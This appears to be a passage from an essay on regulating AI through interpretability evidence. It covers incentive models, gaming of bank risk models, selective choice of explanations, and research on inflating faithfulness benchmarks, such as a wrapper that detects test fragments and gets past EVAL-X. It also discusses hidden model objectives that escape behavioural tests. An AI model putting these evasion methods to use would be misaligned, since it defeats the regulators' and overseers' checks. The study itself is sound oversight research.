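Holmström and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture, describes his work as moving from narrow models of performance pay to models in which firms also rely heavily on non-financial instruments. A regulator could reduce the reward for presentation by attaching no rewards or penalties to the score. The disclosure duty that Amodei proposed is close to this, which makes it similar to a fixed wage. Such a duty works only if developers have their own reasons to do some real analysis.

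Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could likewise have a compliance team produce the scores, while researchers whose pay does not depend on those scores study the model.

### When a score can reward real analysis

A regulator might hope to find a better scoring rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when such a rule exists. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only features, such as test results, that the actions improve. The value of feature i is

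F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j)

where x_j is the effort on action j, α_ji is how much a unit of that effort contributes to feature i, and f_i is an increasing function with diminishing returns.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition depends on κ, the smallest total effort, on any mix of actions, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of effort on the action the evaluator wants. κ cannot exceed 1, because the agent can always use the wanted action itself. If κ is less than 1, the agent can do at least as well with less effort, and no rule that rewards higher features will lead it to put any effort into the wanted action. If κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the features will lead it to put all its effort there.

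In the analysis and presentation example, half a unit of presentation adds as much to the score as a full unit of analysis, so κ is one half. A regulator that sees only this score cannot induce analysis by changing the pass mark or rewarding higher scores.

Using more than one measure can help, even if each is easy to game. In an example from Kleinberg and Raghavan, a teacher grades a student on a test and homework. A unit of effort spent studying adds 2 points to each score, while a unit spent cheating adds 3 to the test and a unit spent copying adds 3 to the homework. To match one unit of studying, the student needs two thirds of a unit of cheating and two thirds of a unit of copying, which is more effort in total. With suitable weights on the two scores, the teacher can get the student to do nothing but study.

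Suppose the regulator adds a second score for how well the developer's explanation predicts the model's behaviour on changed prompts. A unit of analysis adds 1 to each score, a unit of presentation adds 2 to the first score alone, and a unit spent tuning the explanation to the new test adds 1.5 to the second score alone. Matching one unit of analysis now takes half a unit of presentation and two thirds of a unit of tuning, or about 1.17 units. If the regulator gives the first score a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 3, a unit of analysis earns 5 points, presentation earns 4 and tuning earns 4.5. If the second score counted three times as much as the first, tuning would earn more than analysis.

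The benefit disappears if one trick raises both scores. If presentation added 2 to each score, κ would again be one half. The three kinds of evidence in Seth and Sankarapu's pilot would have the same weakness if one trick improved them all. The regulator would have to know which tricks carry over between tests, and Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows exactly how effort affects each feature.

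They also assume that the agent always wants a higher score, whereas a developer seeking a licence may want only to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) covers agents who work just hard enough to be reasonably likely to pass, and who may not fully know the rule. In the single-score example, a pass mark of 10 would still favour presentation, since the team could reach it with 5 units of presentation or 10 of analysis. But the team would then have 5 units left over, which it might use for research.

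### What a regulator can control through an explanation

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, studied a regulator that sees a true but incomplete explanation of a firm's complex model. The explanation is a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few chosen variables, and the regulator can dictate the coefficients. They show that the firm complies on those variables and designs the rest of the model to suit itself.

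For example, a company might ask a hiring manager to explain how his scoring software weighs college degrees. The company then controls how much a degree counts, but the manager can still decide how much CV gaps count. If women have more gaps, the software may score them lower even though the explanation is accurate.

Blattner and colleagues compared this approach with a rule that allows only simple models, which the regulator can understand completely. Let f be the most accurate predictor, which the firm wants, f_P the predictor the regulator would prefer, and x the chosen variables. When both approaches use the same variables, explaining a complex model is better for the regulator if

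min_β E[(f − f_P − xβ)²] < min_β E[(f_P − xβ)²]

In this theory, complex models with explanations are better unless the disagreement between the regulator and the regulated party is large or hard to describe. The test is whether the part of the disagreement that a few variables cannot capture is smaller than the part of the regulator's own ideal model that they cannot capture. The theory also implies that the regulator should choose the variables that best describe the disagreement, whereas many common tools aim to describe the model's average behaviour.

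The researchers tested this on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Their simulated lender predicted repayment from 518 variables, and their simulated regulator wanted smaller differences between minority and other applicants. Each explanation used five variables, and the lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. These were the results on data that the models had not seen:

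| Rule for the lender | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Simple model only | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex model, explanation of average behaviour | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, explanation aimed at the group difference | about 0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

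The targeted explanation almost eliminated the approval gap and gave more accurate predictions than a simple model. A gap in predicted repayment remained, which a regulator that looked only at approvals would miss. That gap would matter if the lender also used the predictions to set interest rates.

This is a favourable case for explanations, because the simulated lender could not falsify them and could only use the freedom they left. The regulator also knew what it and the lender disagreed about, so it knew which variables to ask for. A regulator worried about a hidden objective in a frontier model would not know what to ask for, and it would learn little from a summary of average behaviour if the objective affected one prompt in a million.

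### When firms prefer not to be understood

Blattner and colleagues take the quality of the explanation tool as given. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, let the firm decide how explainable to make its algorithm. The firm chooses a level of explainability x and a probability p that the algorithm complies with the rules. It wants to minimise

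C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) m η(x) F

where C is the cost of changing the algorithm's natural level of explainability and Ψ is the cost of complying, which falls as explainability rises. The last term is the expected fine: the chance of misconduct, times the probability m of an audit, times the probability η that an audit detects misconduct, times the fine F.

Explainability helps a firm find its own faults, but it may also help an auditor do so. Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of misconduct, a 50% chance of an audit and a fine of €10 million, and that audits detect 30% of misconduct. Its expected fine is €300,000. If a clearer algorithm raised detection to 60%, the expected fine would double to €600,000. To keep it at €300,000, the firm would have to use the extra clarity to halve its chance of misconduct.

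Lambin and Raizonville find that audits always encourage explainability if they work equally well on explainable and opaque algorithms. If explainability helps the auditor a lot and the firm only a little, the firm makes its algorithm less explainable than it would without audits. They suggest that in that case a regulator should consider minimum standards of explainability, or no audits. A minimum standard would require someone to define and measure explainability, and firms could then design their algorithms to score well on that measure.

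Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can also encourage or discourage explainability. A regulator may audit firms with more explainable algorithms less often because it expects them to be complying, which rewards explainability. Or it may audit them more often because those audits are more likely to succeed. Lambin and Raizonville call this "regulatory opportunism", and it discourages firms from making their algorithms explainable.

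Their model makes the regulator prove misconduct. They note that firms would have much stronger reasons to be explainable if they had to prove their innocence, as a developer would under a licensing rule. Developers would then have less reason to stay opaque, because they would get no licence with nothing to show, but more reason to offer a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The model cannot show how often firms would do this, because its x stands for real clarity.

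### Banks that measured their own risk

These models show what firms could gain by gaming a rule but do not measure whether firms do it. Researchers have measured it in banking, where regulators have let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses when loans go bad. Banks usually want to hold less of it than regulators would like, because other people bear part of the cost of a bank failure.

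Under the older rules, regulators sorted loans into broad categories, each with a flat capital charge. Basel II, an international standard that Germany introduced in 2007, let banks estimate each loan's risk with internal models. The most important estimate was the probability that a borrower would default within a year. The lower this estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve every model, but many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

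*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses loan records from the German central bank to check the estimates. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose risk estimates determined its capital requirement and others whose estimates did not.

Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same borrower in the same year. A firm might have one loan from a bank that had already moved the relevant portfolio to the new system and another from a bank still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the chance that this firm would default, so the firm's actual condition can't explain a gap between their estimates. The researchers also controlled for differences between banks.

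When the estimate affected capital, the reported probability of default was 22% to 29% lower, which implied capital requirements 12.5% to 17.5% lower. The researchers also calculated that if banks had used the default rates that later occurred, the required capital for these loans would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Several results suggest that incentives caused the gap. It was largest for low-risk borrowers, where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most under the formula. Banks that were short of capital reported lower probabilities, even for the same borrower in the same period. The mismatch between capital and losses was greater under rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. Banks also charged higher interest rates on the loans whose reported risk was low, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than their models estimated.

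Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimate when an existing loan moved to the new system, so banks did not need to falsify existing estimates to produce this result. The underestimates were larger for loans issued in the year after the reform than for loans from the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 percentage point in 2010. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, because the reform changed banks' incentives and the models then performed worse. They think banks exploited their discretion to reduce capital, but they accept that other interpretations are possible.

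### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer under a licensing rule would be in a similar position to these banks. It would build the tools that produced the evidence, gain from a favourable result, and know much more than the officials who approved the tools. The German results suggest that approving a probe in advance would not keep it accurate, since supervisors had approved the banks' models too. They also suggest that the problem would be worst for developers close to a pass mark and under rules that leave developers the most choice.

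The comparison with banks fails mainly because a bank makes thousands of loans, and after a few years anyone with the records can compare its estimates with the number of borrowers who failed to pay. A developer releases only a few models, and a hidden objective might never affect their behaviour in a way that people recognise. Researchers can also check a default estimate without knowing how the bank's model works, because it is a prediction, whereas an explanation can be wrong about the cause even if everything it predicts comes true.

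AI evidence would be easier to check in one respect. A verifier with access to a model's weights can rerun the model under different conditions if it knows which ones to change, whereas a lender can't rerun a borrower's year with a different interest rate.

A regulator could copy part of the German design by phasing in a requirement, so that some probe results counted towards a licence and others did not. If developers reported fewer problems in otherwise similar models when the results counted, that would be evidence of gaming. But the regulator could not tell which set of results was more accurate unless it already knew what was wrong with some of the models.

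## Choosing the explanation that passes

A developer can mislead a regulator without making a false statement. Several explanations often fit the same model, and a developer that computes all of them can file the one that looks best. The filing would describe that analysis accurately but leave out the others.

Before the lender's staff can explain why the model refused the applicant earning £31,000, they have to choose a method, its settings and someone to compare the applicant with. To claim something about how the model treats applicants in general, they also have to choose the cases on which to test the claim. If anyone asks whether the explanation is faithful, the staff have to choose a way to measure faithfulness. Each choice can change the reason they report.

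### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often feature attribution methods disagree and what their users do about it. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers were not comparable across methods and looked instead at whether two methods picked the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each one counted for or against the outcome.

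Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into scores. The simplest is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common:

FeatureAgreement(E_a, E_b, k) = |top(E_a, k) ∩ top(E_b, k)| / k

If one method lists income, postcode and age as its top three inputs and another lists income, savings and occupation, their agreement is 1/3. A stricter score, rank agreement, counts a shared input only if both methods put it in the same position.

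The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on criminal defendants' records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, so that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

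Disagreement tended to increase with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model. The study did not include large language models, which have far more inputs and are far more complex.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that the explanation matched the participant's intuition, which shows that an explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful.

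Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules, such as a favourite method, five had no way to settle them, and two tried to measure which explanation was more accurate. The paper's finding that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no answer therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

These participants had no reason to mislead anyone, but a developer seeking a licence would have the same freedom to choose and a motive to use it misleadingly. Officials who trusted KernelSHAP because it is well known might not ask what results the other methods had given.

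A regulator could require several explanation methods to agree, but agreement would not prove the explanations right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes that developers control the amount of disagreement between explanation methods when they train a model. A developer could use this kind of training to produce the agreement the regulator required.

### Settings, test cases and comparisons

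Even if a regulator names the method, the developer still chooses the settings. LIME's explanation depends on how many altered versions of the applicant's record it generates and how different from the original they can be. The same problem affects counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, because the developer can measure the size of a change in several ways. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a public set of German credit records with 20 inputs per record, and a lender could truthfully give a refused applicant any of them.

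A firm with several equally accurate models could also release the one with the most acceptable explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the same diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.

For claims about a model's general behaviour, the test cases matter too. Suppose a feature labelled "requests for weapons" is active on 95 of 100 such requests in English and on 40 of 100 in other languages. A developer that tested only English could truthfully report 95%. Lan and colleagues advise auditors to look for tests on random samples or on all the data, and for reports of cases where the explanation failed.

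Changing only the comparison input can change the answer. Suppose another lender's model gives one point for every £1,000 of income and five points for every year at the current address, and approves anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant with an income of £31,000 and two years at her address gets 31 + 10 = 41 points, and the model refuses her. The lender wants to report the factor on which she fell furthest behind.

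| Comparison | Average points for income | Average points for address | Applicant's shortfall | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 20 | 19 on income, 10 on address | Low income |
| Applicants who just passed | 36 | 25 | 5 on income, 15 on address | Short time at address |

Both reasons are accurate. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that US regulators give both comparisons as examples of acceptable methods in their official interpretation of the rules on credit refusals.

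The altered prompt in activation patching works in much the same way. In the Eiffel Tower example, the prompt about the Colosseum should pick out components that carry information about the landmark. If researchers used a question about the tower's height instead, they might find components that respond to what the user is asking for. Lan and colleagues recommend using several kinds of altered prompt and reporting how much the results vary.

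### Conflicting measures of faithfulness

A regulator that suspected selective reporting might ask the developer to show that its explanation was faithful. Shanklin and colleagues show that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the named reasons kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the named reasons removed)

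where s(x) is the model's score for the decision it made. A low sufficiency score is good, because it means that the named reasons alone nearly reproduce the decision. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because it means that the decision depended on those reasons.

Suppose a model gives an applicant a refusal score of 0.9. He has a missed payment, a short credit history and heavy borrowing, and the last two matter mostly in combination. The lender can name only one reason.

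| Reason named | Score with only this reason | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this reason | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Short credit history | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The missed payment is the more faithful reason when measured by sufficiency, and the short credit history is when measured by comprehensiveness, so a lender could name either and cite a published measure in support.

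Shanklin and colleagues compared eight such measures and concluded that measurement error does not explain why they conflict. In a refusal notice, the words "missed payment" could mean that the refusal depended on the missed payment, or that the missed payment was enough to cause it. Someone has to decide which claim the explanation makes before anyone can check it. Shanklin and colleagues think the setting can help with that decision. For instance, a refusal notice is supposed to show people where they fell short, which is a reason to compare them with applicants near the pass mark. But the researchers could not settle how a notice should treat an effect that two factors produce together.

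A rule that requires only a "faithful" explanation therefore lets the developer decide part of what the rule means. A developer choosing among four methods, three settings, three sets of test cases, three comparison inputs and three measures of faithfulness can run 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 different analyses. Many would give similar answers, but the developer needs only one that suits it, and the best score tends to rise with the number it tries. Requiring developers to register their choices in advance would reduce this freedom.

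### When the explainer and the reader want different things

Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for many of the purposes lawmakers have in mind. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as scientists debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may challenge it. Everyone in a cooperative setting wants the most informative explanation, but the bank wants one that nobody can contest.

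Bordt and colleagues argue that a customer can use an explanation to challenge a decision, or to do better next time, only if it is true. But for a complicated model there is no mathematically unique way to divide responsibility for a decision among the inputs, so the bank can choose among many defensible explanations. An examiner might show that an explanation is inconsistent with the model, but not that the bank should have chosen a different consistent one. An examiner who can run the model to check the explanation could test the model for discrimination directly, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that the explanation is then useless.

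There is no single true way to divide responsibility for a decision among its inputs, but some explanations are still false, as changing the postcode showed in the first lending example. The same check gives a regulator no grounds to object to a true explanation that the lender chose because it was harmless.

The conclusion that explanations are useless to an examiner is strongest for models with a few dozen inputs, because the examiner can vary them systematically. A language model accepts an almost unlimited number of prompts, so an examiner needs some idea of where to look. A developer's explanation could provide that, but a developer with something to hide would direct attention elsewhere. Bordt and colleagues consider it important that the examiner designs the tests. This fits the simulated credit market that Blattner and colleagues studied, where explanations helped the regulator because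 the regulator chose what the lender had to explain.

Developers and regulators also do not always want opposite things. Bordt and colleagues note that people who expect to keep dealing with each other have a reason to be truthful, because a false explanation loses them trust later. An AI developer would probably file with the same regulator many times. But this incentive works only if the regulator eventually finds out that an explanation was false, and a selective explanation may never turn out to be false.

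Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom firms have in choosing an explanation, but they don't measure how often firms abuse it. Deliberate manipulation is at least possible. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that researchers have shown post-hoc explanations can be made to hide a model's bias. Models that people can read directly should be harder to misrepresent, but Bordt and colleagues knew of no research that had tested them in adversarial settings.

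### Two accounts of one small network

Two careful teams can report different mechanisms for the same kind of network, as in the conflicting peer-reviewed studies that Lan and colleagues describe. So a regulator who asks for evidence about the model's internal mechanism, assuming there is only one, may not avoid these problems.

Given two ways of rearranging a set of objects, the network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Five objects, for example, can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs. The network has only one hidden layer, and researchers can inspect every number in it.

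In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues concluded from four lines of evidence that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the matrices and converts the result back into a shuffle. In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same task and concluded that the network finds the answer by working out which cosets the answer belongs to. A coset is a family of related shuffles, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

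Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of points among themselves. For shuffles of five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Chughtai and colleagues had found these matrices, and the shuffles that move one particular point to another form a coset, so each team had described part of the mechanism.

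Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations in a way that does not depend on how convincing they sound. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy without trying every question. A wrong explanation cannot raise this minimum above the true accuracy, and usually makes it too low to be useful. Using their own explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and ran three times faster than trying every question. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. The result is weaker for the other 55%, whose mechanisms may differ from the explanation in ways Wu and colleagues did not capture.

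A developer that had read both earlier accounts could have filed the one its regulator would prefer, though nobody in this case was trying to pass a test. The first account was incomplete even though four lines of evidence supported it, one more than Seth and Sankarapu's pilot would require.

### Thousands of circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual interpretability tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate circuit.

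Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds. An explanation has to identify which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

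Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, as researchers often do with larger models. They removed every combination of components and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every way of matching its neurons to logical steps that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

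They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that might carry them out. They tested each match causally by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the matching change to the network's activations, and checking whether both gave the same output. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. Intervention can show that an explanation is false, as it did with the changed postcode, but in this network many incompatible explanations passed.

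When Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to large language models. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, and language models learn far more than four. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

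The results mean that a perfect score on a circuit test may not show a regulator which mechanism the model uses. A developer could have dozens of circuits with the same score and choose one whose steps have reassuring labels.

### Why more outputs do not settle the matter

A developer might answer that its explanation has correctly predicted the model's outputs in millions of cases. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) explains why this may not be enough. The paper is about what institutions infer about people, such as whether a job applicant is diligent, but its reasoning also applies to hidden facts about a model.

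Let o be everything that an observer can record and z the hidden fact. A proposed account q states how likely each value of z is, given what the observer recorded. The combined probability is

p_q(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

Summing this over all values of z gives p(o) for any q, so every account fits the records equally well. Collecting more records of the same kind improves the estimate of p(o) but gives no information about which q is right.

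Epidemiologists cannot tell from case counts alone how many people were infected. If a country records 1,000 cases, doctors may have detected 10% of 10,000 infections or half of 2,000. Behavioural tests for hidden objectives fail in the same way, because different objectives can produce the same behaviour. Popoola and Sheppard make a related claim about fairness. They argue that researchers cannot use observational data to establish whether explanations treat groups equally unless they add assumptions about causes.

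Mukundan and colleagues say that solving this problem takes either a justified assumption or a different kind of evidence. For example, an epidemiologist could test a random sample of the population. An examiner with a model's weights can inspect and change its activations, which is a strong argument for interpretability evidence. But Méloux and colleagues had complete access to their networks and still found many explanations. More access would not have helped, because their tests were too permissive. They suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and causally justify leaving out any component. They are not sure that even these tests would leave a single explanation.

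### When one valid reason is enough

One reply is that people often do not need the only true explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view in which an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the model will do or helps someone control it. A refused applicant who learns that she would have been approved with £5,000 more income can act on that, even if 100 other changes would also have worked. An engineer who fixes a fault by changing a circuit behind it may not care that other descriptions of the circuit were possible.

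This is a good reply when the reader can use the reason and check the result. It is weaker when someone else picks the reason. Shanklin and colleagues give an example based on a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to report. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent applications for credit add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect evenly, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the applicant's credit use was recorded wrongly, the notice would give him no reason to check it.

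The reply fails when the explanation is meant to rule something out. A lender that gives a true and innocent reason for refusing a loan has not shown that race played no part. A developer that identifies a circuit for refusing dangerous requests has not shown that no other circuit helps the model comply when the prompt is worded differently.

When evidence leaves several possibilities open, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified under all of them. Someone who only needs the small network to compute XOR can ignore the differences between its 45,543 interpretations, because the network gives the right answer under every one. A regulator could likewise ignore the differences between rival explanations of a frontier model if none of them would be grounds for refusing a licence. But it cannot check this if the developer files only its preferred explanation.

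## Raising the score without a better explanation

A regulator that distrusts a developer's choice of explanation might ask for a score that measures how faithful the explanation is. The developer could then raise the score without changing the explanation, or change the model so that its explanations look better. Researchers have done both in experiments, mostly to test how much a good score proves.

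### Inflating a faithfulness benchmark

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two measures that ranked the refused applicant's reasons in opposite orders, also serve as benchmarks for comparing explanation methods. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised both scores without improving any explanation. They used models that classify text, for example by judging whether a film review is positive, and attribution methods that highlight the 10% of words with the most influence on the verdict. Let f be the model's confidence in its verdict, x the full review and e the highlighted words. Then

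comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e alone) − f(x)

Hsia and colleagues reversed the usual sign of sufficiency, so here a higher score is better on both measures.

Suppose the model is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident once the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. If its confidence fell to 0% instead, comprehensiveness would be 0.7, the maximum for this review. In ordinary use, nobody gives the model a review with its most important words removed, so a developer can change how the model responds to these edited reviews without changing anything a customer would notice.

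Hsia and colleagues did this with a wrapper, a program placed around the original model. They trained a second classifier to detect whether a text was a complete review, a set of highlighted words, or the remainder of a review after someone had removed those words. The wrapper passed complete reviews to the original model. For highlighted words it reported 100% confidence in the verdict, and for remainders 0%. These were the results on film reviews:

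| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Sufficiency before | Sufficiency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (the weight the model gives each word) | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients (how the output responds as the words are phased in) | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

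The model's performance on complete reviews stayed the same, and the highlighted words stayed the same in nearly all cases. But a regulator comparing comprehensiveness scores would have preferred random words with the wrapper (0.65) to LIME without it (0.38).

Sufficiency rose less because the model was already about 86% confident when it saw only the highlighted words. There is also a limit on the two scores together. When they are added, f(x) cancels out and leaves

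f(e alone) − f(x without e)

which cannot exceed 1. Both remaining terms are responses to fragments, so the combined score depends entirely on inputs that occur only in the test. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the wrapper raised LIME's combined score from 0.16 to 1.00.

A regulator with the code could find a wrapper like this one. The same responses would be harder to detect if the developer trained them into the model itself, which Hsia and colleagues did not try. Engineers might also do this by accident if they fine-tuned a model on fragments to improve its benchmark results.

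Researchers had already designed one measure, EVAL-X, to catch a related trick, in which a method highlights a full stop whenever the verdict is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. Anyone who knew the code could recover the verdict from the highlighted character but would learn nothing about the review. EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator, trained on texts with random words missing, which has to predict the right label from the highlighted words and would get no help from full stops or commas.

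Hsia and colleagues got past this check by taking the model's verdict and highlighting the words in the review that were most typical of that verdict in the training data. With ten highlighted words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, against 92.5% for the model on full reviews, a small enough drop to escape detection. With 100 words, it reached 92.4%. The method would have highlighted the same words if the model had reached its verdict for different reasons. In a second attack, they trained their own copies of the evaluator and chose words that the copies associated with the verdict. This attack also passed on accuracy once they highlighted 50 words or more. Keeping an official evaluator secret would therefore give limited protection if developers knew how the regulator had trained it.

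Hsia and colleagues do not object to optimising a benchmark. They point out that competition over ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, produced real advances in computer vision. But they require that a determined effort to raise the score bring the improvement people want. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, this means that no action requiring less effort raises the score as much. Hsia and colleagues do not rule out that someone will find such a measure for explanations, and note that the study of privacy went through many flawed definitions before it reached a rigorous one.

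### What the scores for sparse autoencoders measure

A sparse autoencoder has its own set of scores. It rebuilds a model's activations x as

x̂ = Σ z_j d_j

where z_j is the activity of feature j, which is zero for most features, and d_j is the direction that stands for it. In the standard version, engineers train it to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the gap between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second penalizes active features, which produces sparsity, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers often report sparsity as the average number of active features, and reconstruction as explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder recovers.

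A developer can usually improve either number by making the other worse, and neither depends on whether the features mean anything. Researchers measure that with an automated interpretability score. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "words about deadlines". Another language model then uses the description to guess which of 100 further passages activate the feature. If half of them do and the model guesses 90 correctly, the score is 0.90. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

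Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on language models that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the original and randomised versions. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

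In many settings, the trained and randomised models had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores, while the control's interpretability score was close to chance. On the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The difference was larger for the smallest models, whose randomised versions scored relatively poorly.

This is probably because a random network still gives a word similar activations each time it appears. An autoencoder trained on such a network can learn a feature that responds only to "trainers" or "papers". A language model can easily describe that feature, and the description predicts the feature's activity well. Heap and colleagues accept that such an explanation may be faithful, because passing on which word appeared is a simple computation that a random network performs. But the explanation shows nothing about what the model learned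 in training.

They then measured how widely each feature's activity is spread across different words:

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on word t. A feature that responds only to "papers" has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has H = 3. In trained models H increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers handle more abstract concepts. In random models it tended to stay lower.

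A regulator could not simply require a high H either, because the features from the noise control had consistently high H but made no sense. The trained models differed in having some features with both a high H and a high interpretability score, which an average over all features hides.

Heap and colleagues found that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned something extra from a trained model, though they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra. They tested one family of models and mostly used one language model to write and check the descriptions. A developer could raise the average score by training an autoencoder that favours features for single words, and every description in the filing might still be accurate.

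### Comparing the score with a random baseline

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made parts of the autoencoder random and left the language model unchanged. They first created artificial data from 3,200 known features, combining about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover the features.

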